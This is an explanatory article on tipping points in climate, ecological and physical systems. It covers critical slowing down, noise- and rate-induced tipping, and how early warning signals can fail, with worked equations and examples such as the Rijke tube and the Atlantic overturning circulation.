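# Critical transitions without early warning, and warning signals that prove false

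## Tipping points, critical slowing down and warning signals

A critical transition, or tipping, is an abrupt and often hard-to-reverse shift of a system from one persistent state to another. For example, clear lakes turn turbid, and grassland turns to bare soil. About 34 million years ago, the Earth went from a warm, tropical state to a colder one with ice on Antarctica. Epileptic seizures and market crashes may also be critical transitions. These shifts are hard to predict because the system may change very little until the shift is under way. Researchers in ecology, climate science and several other fields have therefore looked for early warning signals in a system's ordinary fluctuations. The usual signals are rising variance and rising autocorrelation, which researchers interpret as signs that a transition is near.

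Warning signals can fail by not appearing before a transition (a missed event) or by appearing when no transition follows (a false alarm). Both failures are easier to understand once one knows what produces the signals and what conditions they require.

### Stable states and how they vanish

A ball at the bottom of a valley rolls back after a small push, so the bottom is called a stable state. A ridge separates this valley from the next. A ball balanced exactly on top of the ridge would stay there, but the slightest push would send it down one side or the other, which makes the top an unstable state.

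The landscape can change too. Phosphorus builds up in a lake, or meltwater runs into an ocean, and the valley slowly becomes shallower while the ridge moves closer. A bifurcation is a value of the slowly changing condition at which a stable state disappears or loses its stability. Most work on warning signals deals with one type, the saddle-node bifurcation (or fold), in which a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish together. The simplest equation that behaves this way is

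dx/dt = a − x²

where x is the state of the system and a is the slowly changing condition. While a is positive, x stops changing at two values, √a and −√a. Just above √a the right-hand side is negative, so x falls back. Just below it the right-hand side is positive, so x climbs back. That makes √a the stable state. The same check at −√a shows x moving away on both sides, so −√a is the unstable one. As a shrinks, the two states approach each other, and at a = 0 they meet. Once a is negative there is no resting place left and x runs off downwards. In a real system it would run until it reached some other stable state.

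Raising *a* slightly above zero again recreates the old valley, but the ball is now in another one. Conditions may have to go back much further before the system returns to its old state, an effect called hysteresis.

### Why recovery slows

Suppose a disturbance moves the system a small distance y from its stable state, so that x = √a + y. Substituting this into the equation gives dy/dt = −2√a·y − y². When y is small, the squared term is negligible, so y decays exponentially at the recovery rate λ = 2√a. This rate falls to zero as a does, so the system takes longer to recover from the same small disturbance as it nears the bifurcation. This is called critical slowing down.

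Because of the square root, much of the slowing comes late. When a has covered three quarters of the distance to the bifurcation, the recovery rate has only halved. Since λ² equals 4a, λ² falls linearly if a falls steadily. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, extend that line forward to predict whether a system will tip within a chosen period. They caution that a very good fit to a past trend does not guarantee that the trend will continue to a tipping point.

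According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, the physicist Van Hove first identified critical slowing down in magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, and Wissel extended the idea to systems near a bifurcation in 1984. The research programme took its present shape in 2009, when Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that systems with very different mechanisms should show the same symptoms near a threshold. This was attractive because nobody has a model of the climate or of a large ecosystem good enough to calculate where its thresholds lie, and a generic symptom would not require one.

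### The two standard signals

The direct way to measure λ is to push the system and time its return. Experimenters can do this with plankton in a tank, but hardly with an ocean current. Natural disturbances push such systems all the time, however, and the fluctuations that result carry information about λ. The standard model is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

where x now means the distance from the stable state, dW is a stream of independent random kicks and σ sets their size. The first term pulls x back towards zero and the second keeps knocking it away.

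The variance follows from a balance between the two. In a short time dt the pull shrinks x by the factor 1 − λdt, which shrinks the variance by a fraction 2λdt. Over the same time the kicks add σ²dt. The variance settles where the loss equals the gain, at

variance = σ²/(2λ)

For the autocorrelation, take two measurements a time Δt apart. The kicks that arrive in between average out to zero, so the best guess for the second measurement is the first one after decay, x·exp(−λΔt). The correlation between successive measurements, or lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore

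autocorrelation = exp(−λΔt)

When λ goes to zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

If σ = 0.2, measurements are taken once per unit of time, and λ falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance rises from 0.04/2 = 0.02 to 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, and the autocorrelation rises from exp(−1) = 0.37 to exp(−0.25) = 0.78. The average state does not change in this model, but the fluctuations become twice as wide and successive measurements become much more strongly correlated.

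### Computing the signals from a record

Real records have trends, seasonal cycles and gaps, and an analyst has only one record to work with. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) wrote the usual guide to the procedure, *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*. They tried it on a simulated population under grazing, with a known tipping point. Grazing pressure rose steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the population collapsed at about step 970.

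They first cut the record off just before the collapse. Then they detrended it by drawing a smooth curve through the data and keeping only the deviations, because a slow drift in the average can otherwise look like rising variance and autocorrelation. Next they slid a window of 485 points, half the length of the record, along the deviations one step at a time and calculated the variability and lag-1 autocorrelation inside each window. This showed how each indicator changed over time.

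Kendall's tau measures how steadily an indicator rises. It is the number of pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. The series 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.50 has six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for an unbroken fall to 1 for an unbroken rise. In the simulated population, the autocorrelation had a tau of 0.911 on the raw data and 0.944 after detrending.

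A high tau is weaker evidence of an approaching transition than it seems. Neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so an indicator drifts smoothly up or down even when nothing is happening, and the ordinary significance tables for tau do not apply. In a surrogate test, Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series with the same correlation structure as the original but no approaching transition, and counted how often these showed a trend as strong. For autocorrelation, they almost never did (P ≤ 0.001). For the standard deviation, P was 0.073, which misses the usual 5% threshold even though the data were clean, simulated and had a known tipping point.

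The analyst's choices also affect the results. When the smooth curve followed the data too closely, it removed the fluctuations that the method needs, and the trend in standard deviation sometimes turned negative. Dakos and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a range of window lengths and degrees of smoothing. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes complain that many studies still report only one combination.

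### Where the signals are in use

Some of the best support for warning signals comes from experiments in which researchers caused the transition. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes one in which researchers added top predators to a lake over three years until its food web reorganised, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the shift was complete. Laboratory work on lasers and nerve cells had already confirmed that slowing down occurs at bifurcations.

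Outside the laboratory, researchers have applied the signals to financial crises, depression, the firing of neurons, the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon forest, according to Lohmann and Gottwald (2025) in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*. The most prominent case is probably the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, found rising variance and autocorrelation in 150 years of sea-surface temperatures and estimated a collapse around 2057, with a 95% interval from 2034 to 2128. Niklas Boers had already reported warning signals for the same currents in 2021. A response to Boers's study, *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning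 Circulation* (2023), attributed apparent signals in Atlantic salinity data to improving measurement coverage.

Most work on early warning signals is research, not routine forecasting. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes judge that the step from theory to a working forecasting tool is incomplete, and they would treat the signals as evidence of changing resilience, not as predictions of collapse. Results vary considerably by system. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for the collapse of honey bee colonies. Even a real signal may not be worth acting on if the event is rare enough. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) lists the caveats but notes that most early warning signals are still designed to detect critical slowing down.

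### What the method assumes

**Slow forcing.** The formulas for variance and autocorrelation assume that λ is fixed and that the system has settled into its fluctuations. Conditions must therefore change much more slowly than the system recovers, and the random kicks must be much faster than the recovery. The first requirement is hard to meet near the bifurcation, where recovery takes ever longer. According to *Predicting tipping points* (2026), at realistic rates of change the slowing may be detectable only long after conditions have passed the bifurcation. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) adds that the relative speeds are typically unknown for the climate.

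**Small and steady noise.** The linear model holds only close to the stable state. The worked example above breaks this condition if it is read as a saddle-node. A recovery rate of 0.25 means √a = 0.125, which puts the unstable state only 0.25 below the stable one, while the standard deviation has grown to 0.28. Such a system would very probably have tipped already. The noise must also keep the same strength. If σ doubles to 0.4 while λ stays at 1, the variance rises from 0.02 to 0.08, as it did when λ fell to a quarter. The autocorrelation stays at 0.37, so it helps to check both indicators, but this is not a complete safeguard because the kicks themselves may become more correlated over time.

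A warning can be missed if the wrong variable is measured, because a large system slows down in one particular combination of its many variables. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, consider a measured quantity that mixes this combination with another that fluctuates steadily and is unrelated to the tipping. The variance of the mixture still goes to infinity at the bifurcation, but the steady part can hide the rise until very late. In the worked example, the variance rises fourfold, from 0.02 to 0.08. With a constant variance of 0.2 added, the total rises only 27%, from 0.22 to 0.28. Lohmann and Gottwald point out that some variables may even show the opposite trend.

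Detecting critical slowing down requires many measurements, taken at intervals shorter than the system's recovery time. With one measurement every 10 units of time instead of every one, the autocorrelation in the example would rise only from practically zero to 0.08 as the system approached the transition, and few analysts would notice. Many monitoring schemes deliberately space their samples widely to avoid the autocorrelation that this method depends on.

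The record must also be long. In their Atlantic study, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated that with a 50-year window, if conditions take 110 years to reach the bifurcation, a rise in variance becomes detectable at 95% confidence only after conditions have moved more than halfway there. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at that point would take a window of about 75 years. Closer to the bifurcation, the expected wait for a chance escape drops below 50 years and the signal is no longer useful. By their figures, for a system that fits the model, the signal is useful from roughly 47 to 16 years before the bifurcation.

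### Three kinds of tipping

The derivation above starts from a stable state that slowly disappears, and not every abrupt shift begins that way. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, proposed a classification that most of the field now uses:

- Bifurcation-induced tipping happens because slow change in conditions removes the present stable state.
- Noise-induced tipping happens when chance fluctuations carry a system out of a state that is still stable.
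- Rate-induced tipping happens because conditions change too fast for the system to follow its stable state.

Any of these can produce a shift on its own, and Ashwin and colleagues stress that a real system may combine them. Only bifurcation-induced tipping satisfies the theory's assumptions. Noise-induced tipping violates the assumption of small noise, and rate-induced tipping violates the assumption of slow forcing. λ need not approach zero before either of these two, so there may be no slowing to detect. Rietkerk and colleagues therefore leave both out of their review of climate signals.

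A system can also slow down as the theory predicts without anyone detecting it, because the instruments record the wrong variable or take measurements too rarely. In other cases, a single large shock can push a system into another state without any gradual approach to a threshold.

Many false alarms occur because noise grows stronger or measurement quality changes, either of which violates the assumption of steady noise. Some occur even when every assumption on the list holds, because recovery also slows before certain smooth, reversible changes. In these cases, λ falls and the indicators correctly detect it, but no abrupt shift follows.

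## Transitions caused by chance fluctuations

In noise-induced tipping, the system leaves its valley even though the valley's shape hasn't changed, because enough random disturbances happen to push it in the same direction. One standard model is enough to calculate how often this happens and how much anyone could know about it beforehand.

### The double-well model

The landscape has two valleys with a ridge between them:

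V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2

V is the height at position x. The valley bottoms lie at x = −1 and x = 1, at a height of −1/4, and the top of the ridge lies at x = 0, at a height of 0. The system slides downhill at a speed equal to the slope and receives random kicks of strength σ:

dx = (x − x³) dt + σ dW

Close to either bottom, this is the linear model of the previous section with λ = 2. If σ = 0.3, the variance σ²/(2λ) is 0.0225 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The ridge is almost seven standard deviations away, so the system rarely reaches it.

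Over a very long time, the system spends time at each position in proportion to exp(−2V/σ²). That makes positions at the top of the ridge rarer than positions at the bottom by a factor of exp(0.5/σ²), where 0.5 is twice the height of the barrier. The mean wait for an escape into the other valley grows by the same factor. This is the core of Kramers' formula, which for this landscape reads

mean escape time = (2π/√2) · exp(0.5/σ²)

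The √2 comes from the curvature of the landscape, which is 2 at the bottom and 1 at the ridge. A flatter bottom or a flatter ridge would lengthen the wait. The formula holds for weak noise and becomes exact as σ goes to zero. According to Berglund (2011, *Kramers' law*), mathematicians did not fully prove the version for several variables until 2004.

The mean escape time is 4.44 × exp(5.56), or about 1,150 time units, with σ = 0.3, and 4.44 × exp(12.5), or about 1.2 million, with σ = 0.2. Cutting the noise by a third therefore makes the wait about a thousand times longer. Ditlevsen (2015) explains this sensitivity intuitively in *Tipping points in the climate system*. The system needs a run of uphill kicks to get over the ridge, and weaker kicks require a longer run. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length.

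### Why a long wait brings the escape no nearer

Suppose we cut time into equal intervals, each much longer than the recovery time of 1/λ = 0.5 units. Within any interval the system almost certainly returns to the bottom of its valley, so it starts the next one as if nothing had happened. Berglund describes these intervals as repeated attempts to leave, each with the same small probability of success. The waiting times then come very close to an exponential distribution:

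P(wait longer than t) = exp(−t/mean)

With a mean of 1,150 units, half of all escapes come within the first 800 units, and one in twenty takes more than 3,400. The chance of an escape in the next 100 units is 8.3%, whether the system has just settled in the valley or has been there for 5,000 units. Mathematicians call such a process memoryless. A long quiet period is therefore not evidence that a transition is overdue, or that the system is especially safe, unless it changes the estimate of the mean.

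The usual indicators also stay flat. λ is 2 throughout, so the variance remains at 0.0225 and the autocorrelation between measurements one time unit apart remains at exp(−2) = 0.14, apart from sampling error. Ditlevsen simulated this landscape and found no rise in either indicator before the jump. When the landscape instead moved steadily towards a bifurcation in a comparison run, the variance rose clearly and the autocorrelation somewhat less so. Ditlevsen used this contrast in an argument about the abrupt climate shifts of the last ice age.

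Some researchers disputed that warning signals are useless for transitions caused by chance fluctuations. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) mentions this debate. Part of it, with Drake on one side and Boettiger and Hastings on the other, was about signals that appear because researchers select systems that escaped their original stable state.

### The crossing is short

The escape itself takes very little time. Cérou, Guyader and colleagues (2012), in *On the length of one-dimensional reactive paths*, studied the final crossing, from the moment the system last leaves the neighbourhood of one bottom until it reaches the other. By their formula, reducing the noise from σ = 0.3 to σ = 0.2 lengthens the average trip from x = −0.9 to x = 0.9 only from about 5 time units to about 6, while the wait before the escape becomes a thousand times longer.

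The crossing is quick because the system is unlikely to linger on the slope. The slope constantly pulls it back down, so it would need repeated uphill kicks to stay in place. When the noise is weak, a successful climb moves up the slope at about the speed at which the system would ordinarily slide down.

During the climb, the state drifts away from its average, and both variance and autocorrelation rise. But an analyst who takes one measurement per time unit gets only about five readings from the whole crossing, perhaps half of them before the ridge, and these will hardly show in a window of several hundred points. Whether five time units is long enough to act depends on the system, since the unit could be a minute or a decade.

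Most large excursions also end without a transition. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the system, starting from the bottom at x = −1, gets halfway to the ridge. At σ = 0.3, the system then has about a 2% chance of crossing to the other valley before returning to the bottom, so about 49 out of 50 alarms would be false. Even from the top of the ridge, the chance is only 50%. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, warn against treating an excursion before a switch as evidence that the system has lost stability. The excursion may instead mean that the risk of escape is temporarily higher.

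### Timing, average risk and changes in risk

Writers who call noise-induced tipping unpredictable usually mean its timing. They are right, because forecasting when a system will tip would require forecasting the individual fluctuations that push it. According to Ditlevsen, abrupt climate shifts of this type are no more predictable than the noise that causes them, which is perhaps as predictable as El Niño or the weather.

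The average risk is easier to estimate. If the mean escape time is known, the probability of an escape within a period T is 1 − exp(−T/mean), which gives the 8.3% above. One way to estimate the mean is to count past escapes. With 25 escapes from an unchanged system, the standard error is about 20%. If there are too few, the mean has to be calculated from a model. Shi, Serdukova and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure*, calculated mean transition times for algal blooms under Arctic sea ice, where records are short and irregular and the usual indicators are unreliable. They took their parameters from an earlier model and did not fit them to Arctic observations, so their results demonstrate a method but do not estimate the risk for any real sea.

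Small errors in the noise strength σ cause large errors in these estimates because σ appears inside an exponential. If the true σ is 0.30 and an analyst estimates 0.27, the calculated mean escape time is 4,200 units instead of 1,150. The height of the ridge matters just as much, and a record in which the system always stays near the bottom of its valley contains almost no data about the ridge.

An analyst may also be able to detect that the risk has changed. When σ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the variance more than doubles while the autocorrelation stays at 0.14. The rising variance is a false alarm if it is read as a sign of an approaching bifurcation, yet the mean escape time has dropped from 1.2 million units to 1,150. Someone who dismissed the rising variance because the autocorrelation had not moved would be right that no bifurcation was approaching, but would badly underestimate the risk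 of a transition.

A lower barrier can be harder to notice than stronger noise. If the ridge sinks while the bottom of the valley keeps its shape, λ and the everyday fluctuations stay the same. Chekroun and Lucarini therefore recommend estimating recovery and escape risk separately, and using a model or many trajectories to estimate escape risk rather than a single record that ends before the switch.

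### When the valley also grows shallower

Real cases probably often combine the two mechanisms, with conditions drifting towards a bifurcation and noise pushing the system out of its valley before they reach it. We can model this drift by adding a term −cx to V, which tilts the landscape as c grows. The left valley becomes shallower, and at c = 0.385 it disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation. The table follows the left valley at σ = 0.2, using Kramers' formula adjusted for the valley's new shape.

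| Distance covered to the bifurcation | λ | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Mean escape time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.010 | 0.14 | 1.2 million |
| One quarter | 1.70 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 15,000 |
| One half | 1.35 | 0.015 | 0.26 | 440 |

Halfway to the bifurcation, the recovery rate has fallen by a third and the variance has risen by about half, but the mean escape time has fallen by a factor of 2,700. Chekroun and Lucarini attribute this difference to the barrier, which appears in the exponent of the escape formula. Near the bifurcation, the barrier shrinks with the 3/2 power of the remaining distance, while the recovery rate λ shrinks with the square root.

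The faster conditions drift, the closer the system gets to the bifurcation before tipping, because there is less time for a chance escape. If conditions take 10,000 time units to go from the symmetric landscape to the bifurcation, the cumulative chance of tipping before the halfway point is roughly four in five. *Predictability of escape for a stochastic saddle-node bifurcation* (Herbert and Bouchet, 2017) showed that the timing of escape depends on a single number, which increases with the noise and decreases with the speed of the drift. When this number is small, the system escapes slightly after the bifurcation. When it exceeds about 4, the average escape comes before the bifurcation, and when it is large, well before.

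They also found that the timing is more predictable in this mixed case than under noise alone. The escape risk is negligible at first and then climbs steeply, so escapes cluster around a particular time instead of following an exponential distribution. This helps only a forecaster who knows both the noise and the drift. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) attempts to estimate a probability distribution for the escape time from data. For one ice-core record, in which conditions drifted slowly compared with the noise, the estimated escape came significantly before the bifurcation. The mean escape time was sensitive to measurement error and to the analyst's settings, while the median was less so. It was also uncertain whether the record showed a saddle-node bifurcation at all.

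Warning signals can work here because λ does fall, but they have less time to work. Ditlevsen simulated the tilting landscape, running 100 trials at each degree of tilt, to find when the indicators became clearly distinguishable from those of the untilted landscape. This happened about 60% of the way to the bifurcation with records 50 time units long, and about 40% of the way with records of 500 units. In the example above, with its slow drift and σ = 0.2, the warning from the shorter record would usually come too late, though the longer record might give one just in time.

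Very close to the bifurcation, the two mechanisms are no longer distinct. The valley is so shallow that the system leaves before its fluctuations settle into a steady pattern, which leaves no stable behaviour from which to calculate an indicator.

### Flickering between states

Under stronger noise, the system may return to the valley it left. At σ = 0.5, Kramers' formula gives a mean escape time of about 33 units (a rough figure, because the noise is no longer weak), so a record of 1,000 units would contain about thirty switches. Researchers call this rapid switching flickering. *Towards a critical transition theory under different temporal scales and noise strengths* (Shi, Li and Chen, 2016) treats it as a separate regime. With so much noise, there is no single escape to predict. As conditions drift, the share of time that the system spends in each state changes.

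Flickering can serve as a warning because it shows that the system can reach a second state. According to *Early warning signals* (2013), it appears in a record as high variance and as measurements that cluster around two values. For example, a lake gaining nutrients may have occasional algal blooms before it turns permanently turbid. *System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics* (2021) cites a case of this kind and notes that flickering becomes more frequent as a bifurcation approaches, but calls it only a qualitative index.

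Flickering is a weak guide to timing. In the symmetric landscape at σ = 0.5, the system keeps flickering forever and no lasting shift is approaching. The frequency of the switches also depends on the noise. If σ rises to 0.6, the mean escape time falls to about 18 units and the system switches almost twice as often, although the landscape has not changed. Some transitions also have no flickering phase. At σ = 0.2, the system would most likely make one jump and not return.

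Variance alone cannot establish that a system is flickering. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) simulated six systems that flickered on the way to a bifurcation. For comparison, they ran the same systems under fixed conditions and temporarily raised the noise, but the systems did not switch between states. In most of the systems, variance separated the two groups about as well as random guessing. Their neural network, trained on 4,000 artificial series, did much better.

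They applied the network to five real records, each leading up to a shift. It detected flickering in the body temperature of two dormice about to hibernate and in an Ethiopian sediment record of a drying climate. It gave no alarm for two other dormice. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues call these two cases missed detections in one place and avoided false positives in another. Their simulations also left out the hardest comparison, a system that flickers while its conditions stay the same. The network can apparently recognise flickering, but nobody has yet tested whether its alarms distinguish a system that is about to shift permanently from one that will keep switching.

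## Transitions caused by the speed of change

In rate-induced tipping, the valley keeps its depth and shape but moves sideways. The ball lags behind the bottom, and the faster the valley moves, the higher the ball sits on the rear slope. Above some speed, the ridge behind the valley passes under the ball, leaving it on the other side. Peatland may behave this way. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) describes a model in which the soil has a stable state at every fixed air temperature but releases a sharp burst of carbon if the air warms faster than a critical rate.

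### A critical speed without a critical level

The standard example comes from the 2011 paper that introduced the three kinds of tipping:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here λ is an outside condition, such as temperature, not the recovery rate as in earlier sections. The positive constant μ determines the shape of the valley.

At any fixed λ, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ and an unstable one at x = −λ + √μ. A small disturbance from the stable state decays at the rate 2√μ, which does not depend on λ. Raising λ from 0 to 1,000 moves both states by 1,000 units and leaves the gap between them unchanged. No fixed level of λ causes a transition, and an analyst who measured the recovery rate at a series of fixed levels would find no slowing.

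Now let λ rise at a constant rate r. The position of the ball relative to the moving landscape is y = x + λ, and since λ grows by r per unit of time,

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

This equation has the same form as the one for a stationary landscape, with μ − r in place of μ. While r is smaller than μ, the ball settles at y = −√(μ − r), a little behind the bottom of the valley, and moves along with it. At r = μ the stable and unstable states meet and vanish. If r exceeds μ, y grows without limit and the system tips.

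With μ = 1 and a ball that starts at the bottom, the system runs away after about 2.4 time units at a rate of 2, when λ has reached 4.7. At a rate of 1.01, it takes about 30 time units, and λ reaches 31. At a rate of 0.99, the system never tips, however high λ goes.

Slowing down does occur in the moving frame, where the recovery rate is 2√(μ − r) and falls to zero as r approaches μ. An analyst could detect it without knowing λ, because subtracting a steady trend from the record of x leaves the same fluctuations as in y. This helps explain a disagreement in the literature. The 2011 paper remarked that there was no reason to expect the usual indicators before rate-induced tipping, since the valley never loses its stability, but other authors have kept looking for them.

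However, the indicators in this model respond to the speed of change and rise only if the speed rises. At a steady speed of 0.99, the variance would be ten times as high as in a stationary valley, but it would stay level and no transition would follow. If the speed jumped from 0 to 2, the record before the jump would look normal, and the 2.4 time units after it would be too short for a trend to emerge. The indicators can give a useful warning only if the speed rises slowly towards its critical value.

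### Indicators that rise late

Real changes also begin and end, so their size matters as well as their speed. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system as susceptible if the ridge ends up beyond where the ball started. With μ = 1 the ridge is 2 units from the bottom, so a shift of less than 2 is safe at any speed.

Ritchie and Sieber studied a rise of 3 in λ along an S-shaped curve that is steepest at time 0. Without noise, this system tips only if the peak speed exceeds 3, which is three times the limit for a sustained rise because the peak is brief. They chose a peak speed of about 2.8, just too slow to cause tipping on its own, and added weak noise. About 36% of the simulated systems then tipped, although the same noise would almost never have pushed the ball out of a stationary valley.

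When λ was changing fastest, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards. Both indicators are therefore late if the moment of fastest change counts as the tipping point. But the escapes were also most frequent after that moment, around time 1.5, when λ had almost stopped changing, and Ritchie and Sieber concluded that the indicators could still give some forewarning in this example.

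This warning would be hard to use. Its lead of 1.5 time units is only three times the recovery time in the resting valley, and Ritchie and Sieber calculated both indicators from the probability distribution of all possible runs. Someone with a single record would have to estimate them from a window containing only a few independent fluctuations. Rodal, Krumscheid and colleagues did find both indicators rising in a single simulated record, from a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation forced past its critical rate (*Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models*, 2022). But this was one example, and they had to assume when the tipping took place.

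### Alarms that come after the bifurcation

Rapid change also causes problems in systems with an ordinary bifurcation. Radhakrishnan, Pavithran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Early warnings are too late when parameters change rapidly*, using a Rijke tube, a metre-long duct with air flowing past an electrically heated wire mesh. Above a certain heater voltage, sound waves and heat release reinforce each other, and the tube goes from near silence to a loud, regular oscillation. The same instability can damage rocket engines and gas turbines.

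When the experimenters raised the voltage very slowly, the tube began to oscillate at 2.18 volts. This onset is a Hopf bifurcation, at which a steady state loses its stability and the system starts to oscillate. When they lowered the voltage again, the tube did not fall silent until 1.95 volts, so between these two values it can be either quiet or loud.

The warning indicator was the Hurst exponent, which measures how the size of fluctuations grows with the length of the stretch of data. It was between 0.4 and 0.6 in the quiet tube and approached 0 during the oscillation. When it fell below 0.2, an alarm went off and the experimenters intervened.

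| Rise in voltage per second | Voltage at the alarm | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 millivolts | Below 2.18 V | Stop the rise | Tube stayed quiet (20 trials) |
| 30 millivolts | 2.31 to 2.41 V | Cut to 1.96 V | Prevented in 76 of 100 trials |
| 80 millivolts | 2.46 to 2.66 V | Cut to 1.96 V | Prevented in 6 of 100 trials |

When the voltage rose at 30 millivolts per second, stopping the rise no longer helped, because the voltage was already past the bifurcation. Cutting the voltage to 1.96 volts, where the quiet state is stable again, worked after every alarm at 2.37 volts or below and failed after every alarm at 2.39 volts or above. At that speed, the voltage rises from 2.37 to 2.39 volts in less than a second.

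Prevention was possible only because the tipping was also delayed. After the quiet state loses its stability, a disturbance needs time to grow, and the voltage keeps rising in the meantime. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe this delay as a borrowed window of safe operation. The faster the voltage rises, the higher it gets before the oscillation begins. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* reports the same effect in a laboratory gas combustor. But the alarms also come at higher voltages when the voltage rises faster, and at 80 millivolts per second they usually came too late in the window for the cut to work.

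The alarm was late even though the indicator was accurate. The Hurst exponent scored about 0.99 at distinguishing the quiet tube from one in transition, on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Setting the alarm at 0.3 instead of 0.2 produced earlier alarms, but many of them were false. When prevention failed, the tube oscillated for a while, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues could still rescue it by lowering the voltage below 1.95 volts. A late rescue like this is possible only in systems that can survive some time in the bad state.

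The warning time also depends on the indicator. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (Pavithran and Sujith, 2021) describes an earlier experiment with the same kind of tube, in which autocorrelation and the Hurst exponent changed well before the oscillation began, while the variance hardly changed until then. Even with the better indicators, the warning time shrank as the voltage rose faster, following an inverse power law.

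Reversing a change in conditions can itself tip a system prone to rate-induced tipping if the reversal is too fast for the system to follow. Ritchie and colleagues call this return tipping. An operator who reacts to a warning as fast as possible may therefore cause the transition that the warning was meant to prevent.

### Slow systems and short records

A moderate change in conditions can be too fast for a system that responds slowly. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, simulated a harvested population heading for collapse and varied how quickly it responded. They generated 100 records for each response speed, took the last 2,500 points before the collapse, and compared the trends in both indicators with those in surrogate records. About nine records in ten showed a significant rise when the population responded at full speed, but only about four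 in ten did at a fifth of that speed.

They then kept the population's response fixed and changed the speed at which harvesting increased. At the slowest increase, every record showed a significant signal. At eight times that speed, only 60 to 70% did. This was partly because faster change leaves time for fewer measurements before the collapse under any fixed monitoring schedule. But the signals were still weaker at high speed when the number of measurements was the same.

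Whether a record is long enough therefore depends on the system. According to van der Bolt and colleagues, thirty seconds of data can be enough to assess a person's balance, because the body makes many small corrections in that time. A few decades may be too short for the deep ocean or an ice sheet. The researchers also mention fragmented English forests that had not settled into a new equilibrium after 1,000 years. Such a system may look stable while it is already moving towards another state. But the slow response leaves more time to reverse the change, as in the Rijke tube, if someone recognises the problem.

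Measurements from many places might partly replace a long record. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that spatial indicators, which compare different locations instead of successive moments, can give reliable warning even when conditions change rapidly. This works if the locations influence one another only weakly, as may be the case in some forests, but the warning disappears if the influence is strong.

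### Extrapolating an accelerating change

Forecasts of the tipping date are even more sensitive to speed. The method described earlier extends the squared recovery rate along a straight line to zero, which assumes that conditions change at a steady pace. In the equation dx/dt = a − x², the squared recovery rate is 4a. If a falls ever faster, as 1 − (t/100)², the bifurcation comes at t = 100. At t = 50, extending the current slope gives a date of 125, and a straight line fitted to the previous 20 time units gives about 145. Both forecasts are far too late, even though the signal is real and the data are perfect.

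A change that slows or reverses can instead produce a false warning. Ashwin and colleagues (2025) simulated conditions that approached a bifurcation and then turned back. The recovery rate fell, and extrapolating it predicted a transition that never came. Even when conditions moved steadily in one direction, the predictions quickly lost skill as the forecast period grew longer.

The main concern is acceleration that comes from another part of the system. A slow system may drive one that reacts much faster (20 times faster in one example). While the slow system is stable, conditions for the fast one barely change. Once the slow system tips, it can push the fast one past its own bifurcation before the slow transition has finished. Trends from before the slow transition are therefore of little use for predicting when the fast system will tip. A useful warning can come only while the slow system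 is already tipping, even if the original change in conditions took far longer.

### The Atlantic circulation and the pace of warming

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is one candidate for rate-induced tipping. In the 1990s, researchers used a simplified ocean model to show that a fast rise in greenhouse gases could stop the circulation while a slower rise did not. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found the same in a much more detailed climate model. They raised carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level to about four times that level at three different speeds.

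When carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 or 5 parts per million per year in the simulations, the circulation began to collapse at about 2°C of warming. When carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million per year, the circulation remained strong to the end of the run, when warming had reached 5.5°C. The observed increase over the past decade was 2.6 parts per million per year.

Under slow warming, the ocean's surface and interior become less dense at about the same rate, so surface water in the north can still sink. More evaporation and less meltwater from sea ice also make the Atlantic saltier, which helps the water sink. Under fast warming, the surface becomes less dense before the interior can adjust, and sinking stops. Fresh water then accumulates in the north and weakens the circulation further.

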